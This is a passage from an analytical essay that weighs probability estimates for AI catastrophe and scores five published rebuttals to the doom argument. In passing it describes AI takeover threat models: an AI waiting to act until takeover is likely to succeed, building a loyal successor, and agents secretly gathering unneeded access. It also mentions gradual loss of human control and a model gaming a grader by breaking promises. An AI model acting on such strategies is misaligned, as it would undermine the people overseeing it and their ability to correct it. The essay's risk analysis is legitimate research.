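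Dependence between the premises also affects how much an objection should lower the estimate. If new evidence cuts the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 25%, the correct total falls by half, to 18.3%. The average for each premise falls from 50% to 30%, and multiplying those averages as if the premises were independent gives 2.7%, which counts the same evidence three times. For example, Kutasov and colleagues' success in training Claude to behave well in unfamiliar situations is a reason to lower the probability of the misalignment premise. A critic who also uses it to lower the probabilities of the power and defeat premises has to show that it would still lower them if the AI were badly misaligned.

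The power and defeat premises are also linked through the AI's own judgment. Strong defenses discourage an AI from trying to take power, so one that does make a serious bid has probably judged that it can win. Its probability of success, given that it tries, may therefore be higher than a critic would guess from the strength of the defenses alone.

A single total can also hide how the risk is distributed. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that the uncertainty around each step matters at least as much as the central estimate. Suppose doom requires all of six independent steps, each equally likely to have a true probability of 90% or 10%. The average chance of doom is then 1.6%, but in a typical case, with three high steps and three low ones, it is only 0.07%. More than half the total risk comes from the one combination in 64 where all six steps are high and doom has a 53% chance. Finding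 out whether that combination is the real one would be far more useful than refining the average.

### Which outcome needs more to go right?

All these calculations treat doom as the outcome that requires many things to happen. Soares (So8res, 2022) argues the reverse in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He thinks most possible futures end in ruin, and that people can avoid it only by following a narrow and treacherous course. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

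The estimate depends heavily on whether the argument lists conditions for doom or conditions for survival. If someone gives 50% to each of six conditions, the probability of doom is 1.6% when doom requires all six and 98.4% when survival does. The difference comes entirely from the structure of the argument, because the person has expressed no view about AI in either case.

The right structure for the estimate depends on whether one success is enough to protect everyone. If ten companies build superintelligence, each has an independent 90% chance of aligning it, and a single failure is fatal, humanity's chance of survival is only 35%. But if society has two independent safeguards that each work 90% of the time, and either is enough, its chance is 99%. Soares's view is therefore strongest if one misaligned system could defeat everyone else, including the people and AI systems trying to stop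 it. The evidence for this defeat premise is mixed.

### Four ways to survive

Philosophers have also worked out a version that starts from survival. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), describe four ways in which humanity might come through:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
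- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy humanity.

They compare these to four coins tossed one at a time. Humanity survives as soon as one lands heads, so doom requires four tails. Each percentage in the table is the chance that a story comes true if the ones above it have failed.

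| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of doom | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

For the alignment fan, the four chances of failure are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.216. Someone who gives every story between 5% and 25% should put doom between 32% and 81%. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, which is an arithmetical slip.)

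Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. They consider the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable because AI still attracts a lot of money and talent, a ban would have to hold in every country, and powerful AI might compete with people for resources. They also calculate that if the two plateaus together have an 80% chance, alignment or oversight must succeed in at least 75% of the remaining cases to keep the risk of doom to 5%. Keeping it to 1%, the standard many skeptics set, requires success in at least 95% of them.

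They estimate a slightly different risk from others in this debate. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not AI that rules politically while leaving people mostly free. They also consider a few thousand years, which makes oversight look much worse than it would over a century. A 0.1% chance of fatal failure each year adds up to about 7% by 2100 but 63% over a thousand years. They expect dangerous periods to recur as AI gains new abilities. A critic could reply that defenses may improve faster than the dangers grow. If the 0.1% yearly risk halved every fifty years, the total would never exceed about 7%.

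The moderate optimist's numbers are also more optimistic than they look. The 50% chance that oversight works applies only if science has found no barrier, governments have failed to impose a ban and developers have failed at alignment. In such a world, oversight may be poor too.

Replies to the paper raised other problems. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) observes that it reverses the usual starting point by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what might prevent this. That puts the burden of proof on the optimist, but it doesn't change the arithmetic, since doom still requires every safeguard to fail. Leonard Dung objects that there may be other survival stories, such as aligned AI systems restraining misaligned ones. If that had a 30% chance of working after everything else failed, the moderate optimist's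 estimate of doom would fall from 6.25% to 4.4%. In reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating how likely a friend is to skip a party by listing possible reasons. A list that includes illness, a better party and a canceled babysitter probably covers most of the likely ones.

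Carlsmith's figure has the opposite bias. He calls it a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false, and he would add a percentage point or two to allow for this. His estimate and theirs cover different outcomes and periods, so they are not the two ends of one range.

### Adding the scenarios

A total for AI doom has to include all four scenarios. If they can't happen together, their probabilities simply add up. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

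1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − d)

where a, b, c and d are the separate probabilities. The difference is small when the numbers are low. The following figures are invented to show the method.

| Scenario | Before objections | After a critic cuts both takeover scenarios to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by one system | 3% | 0.3% |
| Takeover by many systems | 4% | 0.4% |
| Gradual loss of control | 4% | 4% |
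| Catastrophe caused by people using AI | 2% | 2% |
| Sum | 13% | 6.7% |
| At least one, if independent | 12.4% | 6.6% |

The critic's excellent objection to takeover has only halved the total. To get below 1%, the critic would also have to answer the other two scenarios, which objections about an AI's motives hardly affect. The scenarios aren't really independent, since all four need capable AI, so an objection to the capability premise would lower the estimate in every row.

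The last adjustment is for the possibility that the whole calculation is wrong. Carlsmith had two general doubts of this kind. His story felt like "a very specific way things could go", and such stories about the future usually turn out to be wrong. On the other hand, most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI, which could have pushed his estimate up. A simple way to include such doubts is

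final estimate = t × model's estimate + (1 − t) × fallback estimate

where t is the probability that the model is sound, and the fallback is what a person would believe without it. Suppose a critic's model gives 1%, the critic trusts it 80%, and the fallback is 10%. The final estimate is then 2.8%. Even if the model gave 0%, the result would be 2%. For someone whose model gives 95%, the same formula lowers the estimate to 78%. Very high and very low estimates both need great confidence in a model, and the fallback brings back the dispute about starting probabilities.

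### What people estimate

Another check is to compare the result with other people's estimates, although these often measure different things.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 superforecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | 1% |
| Skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse caused by AI | By 2100 | Median 0.12% |
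| Concerned specialists in the same collaboration | The same | By 2100 | Median 20% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Not specified | Over half said at least 10% |

The figure for researchers comes from a survey that Grace and her colleagues conducted in 2024 and published in 2026. They surveyed 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites the survey to show that concern isn't a marketing strategy, because most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. He also reports that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

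The survey is good evidence that concern is common among people who understand the technology. It is weaker evidence that their estimates are right, because knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting how governments or armies will respond to it.

Forecasting tournaments are meant to solve the expertise problem by including people with proven forecasting records. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. According to Hadshar, who wrote about the project with the institute, it rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accurate predictions. The two groups still disagreed widely about extinction from AI at the end, as did the two sides in the institute's later collaboration.

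The superforecasters' record on AI has since become less impressive. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it". Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies passed that figure by July. Todd also underestimated progress. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

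These errors are a good reason to distrust slow forecasts of capability, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI will be misaligned or whether people could contain it. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration already expected AI to overtake people by 2100, so being wrong about the pace wouldn't by itself undermine their 0.12% estimate. It would matter if that estimate depended on society having decades to adapt. The worriers haven't earned as much credit for their forecasts of doom as for their forecasts of capability, because no one can yet score a forecast of doom.

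Some well-informed people have recently sounded more alarmed. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, once put the chance of doom at 50/50 "shortly after you have AI systems that are human level", as Alexander reports. Forbes Australia reported that in November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His warning is striking given his long experience in alignment research, but it can't be used directly in a calculation, because "high" could mean 15% or 60% and a takeover need not be permanent.

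Readers can also mistake what a percentage refers to. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a panel of AI experts, the experts predicted that 23% of the panel would later say that events had matched a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The original wording made this look like a 23% chance of that scenario, and the institute corrected it after readers, including the blogger titotal, objected. Using this share of votes as a probability in a formula would give a meaningless answer.

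### Moods with decimal points

Pinker objects to estimating such probabilities at all and calls them "moods with decimal points". Carlsmith's own account partly supports him, since Carlsmith wrote that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% "depending on my mood" and on which considerations were on his mind. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but no such record exists for superintelligence.

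Carlsmith answers that vague words hide the same uncertainty and make it harder to discuss. Once two people give numbers for each step, they can see, for instance, that they agree about incentives but disagree about whether people would contain the damage. People also have to decide whether to ban, slow or continue AI development, and any choice amounts to a bet on the risk, even if nobody states the odds.

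Subjective probabilities can be informative even for events that don't repeat under identical conditions. Superforecasters earned their name by giving accurate probabilities for such events, including elections and wars. But those questions were settled within months or a few years, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Estimates of doom get no such feedback, and skill at short-term questions may not carry over.

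Pinker is therefore right to object to false precision. The difference between 5% and 7% in Carlsmith's calculation is meaningless, and a critic who reports a risk of 0.83% is claiming knowledge that nobody has. His objection doesn't apply to larger differences, such as the one between 0.1% and 20%, which come from identifiable disagreements about how the world works. Pinker relies on such differences himself. He reports that Alexander puts the chance of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, and jokes that this makes it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The joke works only if Alexander's estimate is definite enough to be too high.

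## Testing the systematic rebuttals that exist

Few critics have tried to answer the whole case for AI doom, partly because its supporters have never agreed on one version of it. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose critics say their AI work will destroy the world, complained in November 2025 that there was "no standard argument to respond to". They replied instead to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Five broader attempts come from Grace, the blogger titotal, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Pinker, and Williams.

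### Looking for gaps

Grace divides the argument into three parts and looks for places where a part doesn't follow. The argument needs all three, so one gap that nobody can fill would break it. But Grace doesn't claim to have found such a gap. She says a gap is "not necessarily unfillable", and that others may have filled some of hers in work she hasn't read. Most of her objections are therefore undercutting.

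She gives no probabilities, but the gaps would have to raise a lot of doubt to make the whole argument very unlikely. If a reader gives each of the three parts a 50% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the whole argument still has a 12.5% chance. To bring that down to 1%, the reader would have to give each part only about a 22% chance. Finding a gap in an argument rarely justifies that much doubt about its conclusion.

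Her essay is more useful than a list of doubts because she describes, for each gap, what the future might look like if the gap matters. In one future, companies that want AI without goals have no trouble building it, and training never unexpectedly produces an agent. In another, developers who train a system to care about what certain people care about usually succeed, and it becomes hard to tell the system from those people. In a third, superintelligent AI speeds everything up, but someone who heard only a system's intentions couldn't guess whether they came from a machine or a person.

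Events since 2022 have left the first of these sketches mostly untested, because the leading companies have been trying to build agents. The second fits some of the work on Claude, but not the late version of o3, which broke its promises when it predicted that the grader would reward doing so.

The sketches also describe different worlds. If few systems have goals, it hardly matters whether their goals are good. A critic can use both objections, but has to judge the second assuming the first is wrong. In that case, people have built strongly goal-directed AI despite the reasons for caution, so they may have been careless about its goals too.

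*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) answers Grace's points one by one. It argues that earlier work deals with some of them and that others no longer apply if the doom argument is changed slightly. One change is to define goal-directedness as the ability to achieve objectives reliably, which becomes more dangerous as the objectives become more complex. Under this definition, a system does not have to resemble a utility maximizer to be goal-directed. An AI that could reliably run a large company would be highly goal-directed even if it consisted of only simple rules.

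This removes an ambiguity, but it doesn't answer Grace's underlying question of whether a system that reliably achieves one objective will also seize every opportunity to advance it. Jenner and Treutlein expect complex objectives to lead to instrumental convergence, but Thorstad's criticisms apply to that step. Jenner and Treutlein also don't discuss how hard alignment is, when a catastrophe might happen or how likely it is. They conclude that Grace's objections are not a strong case for dismissing the risk, which is compatible with what she says about them.

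### Two targets

titotal, a computational physicist, makes a more positive case in *The bullseye framework* (2023). titotal pictures the counting argument as a large board of possible AIs with a tiny safe target on it, and replies that developers aim at that target and discard the systems that miss. There is also a second board, on which the target is the ability to conquer the world, and almost everything misses it, including eight billion human beings. Humanity is safe if AI hits the first target before it hits the second.

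An AI may or may not want to take over, and may or may not be able to, so there are four possible outcomes. Wanting to and being able to may be correlated, as titotal notes. To see why this matters, suppose that 20 out of 100 advanced systems want to take over and 10 could. The numbers are invented, and the outcome names follow titotal's.

| Outcome | Wants to take over | Could take over | Systems, if the two are unrelated | Systems, if ability encourages ambition |
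|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed tool | No | No | 72 | 78 |
| Warning shot | Yes | No | 18 | 12 |
| Friendly superman | No | Yes | 8 | 2 |
| Extinction or enslavement | Yes | Yes | 2 | 8 |

There are nine potential warning shots for every potential disaster if an AI's desire to take over is unrelated to its ability to do so, but only one and a half if the two are correlated. titotal suggests that weak AIs may not want to take over because they realize they would lose. That would mean fewer warnings, and titotal is counting on warnings to give people the time and information to make AI safe, strengthen their defenses or stop.

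titotal gives six reasons why AI is likely to miss the second target or hit the first. One is that training removes flaws only where they affect a system's main work. Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories and still played brilliant chess. Since nobody trains an AI to conquer the world, titotal expects it to be bad at conquest. An AI can't reliably correct itself either, because it has to use the same flawed judgment. If it were certain that the Earth is flat, more thinking would only give it more elaborate conspiracy theories.

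Another reason is that some problems are too large to calculate. The Schrödinger equation describes how the particles in atoms behave, but solving it exactly for even a few atoms would take more units of memory than there are atoms in the universe, so physicists use approximations and check them against experiments. titotal argues that every plan for world domination would include steps that can't be calculated exactly, so an AI would need trial and error that people could notice.

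titotal also expects teams of specialized AIs to beat general ones, just as a runner, a cyclist and a swimmer would beat the best triathlete in a relay. A general AI might then be only a manager, which people could replace if it rebelled.

These arguments were stronger in 2023. The flaws that matter for a takeover are in hacking, planning and persuasion, skills that are becoming part of AI's ordinary work. Williams reports that in 2026 AI systems found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. The point about specialists is also much weaker now, since Claude, a general model, helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The point about trial and error holds up better because it doesn't depend on how clever the AI is.

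Two of titotal's reasons seem to conflict. One is that AIs will rebel too early to succeed, because each risks soon being replaced by a stronger rival with different goals. This applies to what titotal calls "fanatical maximisers", which pursue one fixed goal at any cost. The other is that AIs won't be fanatical maximisers, because training keeps changing their goals and rewards flexibility. A flexible system wouldn't care if its developers rewrote its goals, so it would have no reason to rebel early.

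The two can still work together as a dilemma in which fanatical AIs give themselves away and other AIs don't try to conquer anything. But this misses an AI between the extremes, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, with stable goals, patience, and the ability to build a loyal successor.

Besides attacking particular takeover stories, titotal explains how humanity could survive. The rebuttal ends with two stories of success, and titotal considers each far more likely than an accidental AI apocalypse. In one of them, specialized AIs surpass people at every task, and the first general AI only assigns work to them. If someone asks for a Renaissance-style painting of a local park, the general AI assigns the job to a camera drone, a program that picks the best view, an image generator and a painting robot.

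The story explains why no machine seizes power, but not who would still make decisions once managers of this kind assigned all the work. titotal also thinks malicious people are a much greater threat than AI with its own aims and should be the main concern. The case therefore addresses the two takeover scenarios, and it makes one of the others look worse.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) is about what happens after a capable system exists. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and oppose treating it as a separate species. They expect it to transform society, but at a pace set by people and organizations. Narayanan's slides for the paper divide this process into four stages.

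| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| New methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Products | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | Individuals using AI to make simple apps |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization |

The early stages can be very fast, but the last takes decades because people have to learn new skills and organizations have to change how they work. Even replacing one model with another causes problems for users. When users protested in 2025 about losing the "personality" of an older version of ChatGPT, Narayanan called such changes "a whole new switching cost", according to O'Reilly, a technology publisher.

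The argument depends on the difference between capability and power. An AI may be able to run a bank, but it has no power over one until somebody gives it accounts, passwords and authority. If people grant these slowly, they can watch how the AI behaves and take back access if necessary. This is a good objection to the later part of *AI 2027*, in which officials quickly hand authority to Agent-5.

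The argument from slow adoption is much weaker against the earlier part of the scenario, which takes place inside the company that built Agent-4, because AI companies adopt their own systems first. Slow adoption limits how much power people give to AI, but an AI might also take power by stealing money or breaking into computers, neither of which requires waiting for customers.

In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic on LessWrong objects that Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that AI is normal doesn't follow from their claim that its impacts arrive gradually. The critic also expects a gradual start, and agrees with some of the policies they propose because AI is *not* normal. The objection is fair, because AI doom is a claim about how the change ends, which the speed of its start doesn't determine.

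theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI will learn to do everything people can do, but better. Companies can pay people to record themselves doing a task and then train AI on the recordings, and theahura has heard no good explanation of why any task should be out of reach, including managing other AIs. This settles less than theahura suggests, because a company run by such an AI would still need licenses, customers and machinery. But it does weaken the case for slow adoption. Much of the delay comes from established organizations changing their habits, and a new company staffed by AI would have none to change.

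Narayanan has also described a future in which chief executives leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites this to argue that such a technology is hardly normal. The example matters more to the argument about gradual loss of control. An executive who approves every recommendation keeps the job title but no longer runs the company, and this can happen without anyone having to decide that AI should take over. If competitors do the same, going back becomes expensive.

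In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) added that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also warned that readers who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood the thesis. Their warning makes sense, because the thesis is mainly about what people do with a model. But if a disappointing model doesn't support the thesis, an impressive one may not count against it, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

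A change in Narayanan's statements about AI improving itself partly solves this problem. O'Reilly reports that in 2025 Narayanan didn't expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to the usual pattern of slow adoption. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. He still thinks that no achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. The newer wording is better because it gives a condition under which the framework would fail. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is early evidence about that condition, but Narayanan doesn't say how much acceleration would be enough to meet it.

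Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a nonprofit that will study this question along with the obstacles to adoption. They want many kinds of defense against AI, not only alignment, and say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience helps whether the attacker is an AI or a person, so it covers more scenarios than most objections do. But society can recover only if people are still in charge, and a plan that works well for a small risk may not be enough for a large one.

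### Right direction, wrong speed

Williams counts Narayanan and Pinker among the "responsible" skeptics, who accept that AI is advancing quickly and that machines could in principle match human abilities. He shares much of their skepticism but says the arguments for it establish little. He divides the view he doubts into three claims, and he thinks the best skeptical arguments are against the speed or scale of change in each claim, not its direction.

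| Claim | Direction | Speed or scale in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | AI will take over much of the work of building better AI | Within a few years, with a dramatic acceleration |
| Superintelligence | AI will become more capable than people | Quickly, and at virtually every cognitive task |
| Transformation | AI will change society profoundly | Perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade |

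Of the five works, this one is the most careful about its own limits, and it makes large concessions. The people Williams criticizes also have a better forecasting record than many of their critics. He notes that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

None of the three claims is that AI will have bad goals or seek power. Someone could accept all three and expect a wonderful future, or reject them and still expect people to lose control in 2090. Williams's case is therefore only a partial answer to the doom argument, though it is a strong answer to one kind of excitement about AI.

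"Slower" can also mean very different things. If a transformation expected to take three years takes ten, companies and governments would still have to adapt faster than they did to the internet. If it takes sixty, they could learn from several generations of AI. Williams accepts that the people he calls crazy might be right, and thinks this should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the safety debate should center on an intelligence explosion. He has a point about the doom argument as a whole, because a critic who wins the dispute about speed has answered only one of the four scenarios.

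### Scenarios that sound preposterous

Pinker attacks the doom argument more broadly than Williams does. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that the debate is "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, psychology, the history of technology and real AI. He argues that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another.

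This could be a serious undercutting objection, since a long chain of doubtful steps gives its conclusion little support. But Carlsmith gives a separate probability for each step, so a critic has to say which one is too high. Pinker also writes about the bad habits of the community that worries about AI, but even if he is right about them, that doesn't show which premise is false.

Pinker's letter and essay of 2026 are more specific, and they make concessions. He acknowledges in the letter's subtitle that the dangers of AI are real, and he separates AI safety from AI doom in the essay's subtitle. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, introduced an interview with Pinker by asking whether intelligence brings a desire for power (the power premise), what "superintelligence" means (the capability premise), and where estimates of extinction come from (the arithmetic). None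 of these questions is about people handing over control to AI that behaves as intended.

The essay opens with the deadly ending of *AI 2027*, and in the letter Pinker picks out the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. These stories are easy to reject because they are so detailed, and every added detail makes a story less likely. Even if a takeover were certain, a story with ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, would have only an 11% chance of coming true in full. A critic can therefore reject any particular story without learning much about whether AI will take over in some other way.

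Pinker's most useful argument against defeat is that AI depends on people. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the exchange, presents this dependence as Pinker's insurance against an apocalypse, and Alexander's answer as a prediction that people will hand over the power themselves. If Alexander is right, the protection is temporary. Robbins also mentions safeguards that include liability and payment for harm. Such rules give companies a reason to be careful but do little to deter terrorists or a ruler who controls the courts.

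In his open letter, Alexander defends the capability premise well against Pinker's view of intelligence. But his defense gives no reason to think the resulting AI would have bad goals, so their disagreement about capability alone doesn't settle whether doom is likely.

Pinker turned down Alexander's challenge to a public debate because debates reward clever put-downs, and he suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions. Such bets would test both of their views better than a debate would. A good bet would specify a result that one side expects and the other doesn't, such as whether AI agents will collect passwords they don't need during ordinary work. If 2028 arrives without a catastrophe, that would be evidence against the fastest timetables but would barely weaken the six premises.

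### How the five works score

The first table applies five of the six tests for a rebuttal. "Partly" means the work makes a real attempt but leaves out an important part.

| Test | Grace | titotal | Narayanan and Kapoor | Pinker | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a premise and attacks its strongest version | Yes: goes through the argument part by part | Partly: names values and capability, but mainly answers fanatical maximizers | Partly: disputes the pace of change, but not what AI might do inside a laboratory | Partly: has a specific view of intelligence, but picks extreme stories as targets | Partly: states his opponents' claims fairly, but bad goals are not among them |
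| States how far the probability falls | No: gives no figures | No: says only that doom is unlikely | No: describe an expected course without odds | No: dismisses such figures as moods | No: says "slower" without saying by how much |
| Keeps its parts consistent | Partly: the gaps belong to different futures | Partly: early rebellion needs the fixed goals that titotal doubts | Partly: their view of self-improving AI changed | Yes: limited knowledge and dependence on people fit together | Yes: accepts the direction and doubts the pace |
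| Fits the AI of 2025 and 2026 | Partly: one future has little demand for agents | Partly: expects specialists to beat general models | Yes: the 2026 version allows for self-improving AI | Partly: accepts real dangers, but expected progress to stall | Yes: starts from the results of 2026 |
| States what would overturn it | Partly: describes futures to compare with events | No: promises to reassess, but names no finding | Partly: names a discontinuity, but no threshold | Partly: favors bets on predictions, but failed ones haven't changed his view | Partly: his opponents' claims have dates, but his own alternative doesn't |

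The remaining test is whether a rebuttal covers all four scenarios. None of the five does, though Narayanan and Kapoor come closest.

| Scenario | Grace | titotal | Narayanan and Kapoor | Pinker | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by one system | Partly: any unfilled gap would block it | Yes: trial and error slows the AI and exposes it | Partly: adoption is already fast inside AI companies | Partly: knowledge still requires experiments | Yes: slower self-improvement makes it less likely |
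| Takeover by many systems | Partly: decent goals would make it harmless | Partly: rivals may expose each other, or make deals | Partly: people gain time to build defenses | Partly: AI needs human workers, but only for now | No: it doesn't need fast progress |
| Gradual loss of control | No: AI can displace people without bad goals | No: no AI has to rebel | Partly: change is slow, but managers may defer to AI | No: nobody has to want power | No: a gradual change can still be permanent |
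| Catastrophe caused by people using AI | No: her argument is about AI's own goals | No: considers it the greater threat | Partly: resilience also protects against human attackers | Partly: liability restrains companies more than criminals | No: a dangerous skill may come before superintelligence |

### The strongest rebuttal that fits together

A better rebuttal can combine parts of these works with the objections to individual premises, but not all of them are compatible. For example, a critic who relies on AI to defend people can't also assume that AI will stay weak. Competition between companies makes it harder for one system to get far ahead, but it also pushes everyone to hand more decisions to AI. The following version accepts the capability premise and acknowledges this drawback of competition.

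People will probably build AI that outperforms the best humans at the work that brings power, and some of it will have stable goals. But training doesn't pick goals at random, and developers have found serious faults and removed some of them. An AI with bad goals also has little reason to attempt a takeover unless it is likely to win. Several companies have models of similar ability, new weapons take time to build, and AI still needs human workers. Early attempts will probably fail and lead people to strengthen their defenses. That gives about a 20% chance that AI with badly wrong goals seriously attempts a takeover by 2100, and a 15% chance that such an attempt gives it permanent control, which makes 3%. A gradual and permanent loss of control adds 2%, because competition encourages it but slow adoption leaves time to reverse course. A permanent catastrophe caused by people using AI adds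 only 1%, because the same defenses help and permanent rule is hard to achieve. The total is 6%. If there is a 20% chance that this reasoning is unsound, and concerned specialists' estimate of 20% applies in that case, the final figure is about 9%. This case would fail if one company's lead kept growing as AI sped up its research, if agents in unrelated jobs secretly gathered access they didn't need after clear instructions to stop, or if a government tried to take back an important function from AI and couldn't.

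These percentages are judgments. The 15% chance of success is the least reliable, because an AI may wait to act until it is likely to win. If waiting raises that chance to 50%, the takeover scenarios contribute 10% instead of 3%, and the final figure rises to about 14%.

The choice of fallback matters less than one might expect. The specialists' 20% covers a narrower outcome than AI doom, so it may be too low. A critic who prefers the skeptics' 0.12% gets a final figure of about 5%. Getting that figure below 1% is much harder. With the specialists' fallback, the critic would need more than 95% confidence in the reasoning, even if the reasoning implied zero risk. With the skeptics' fallback, the critic would have to lower the 6% risk estimated from the reasoning to about 1.2%, which would require much better answers to the gradual loss of control and to misuse than any of the five works provides.
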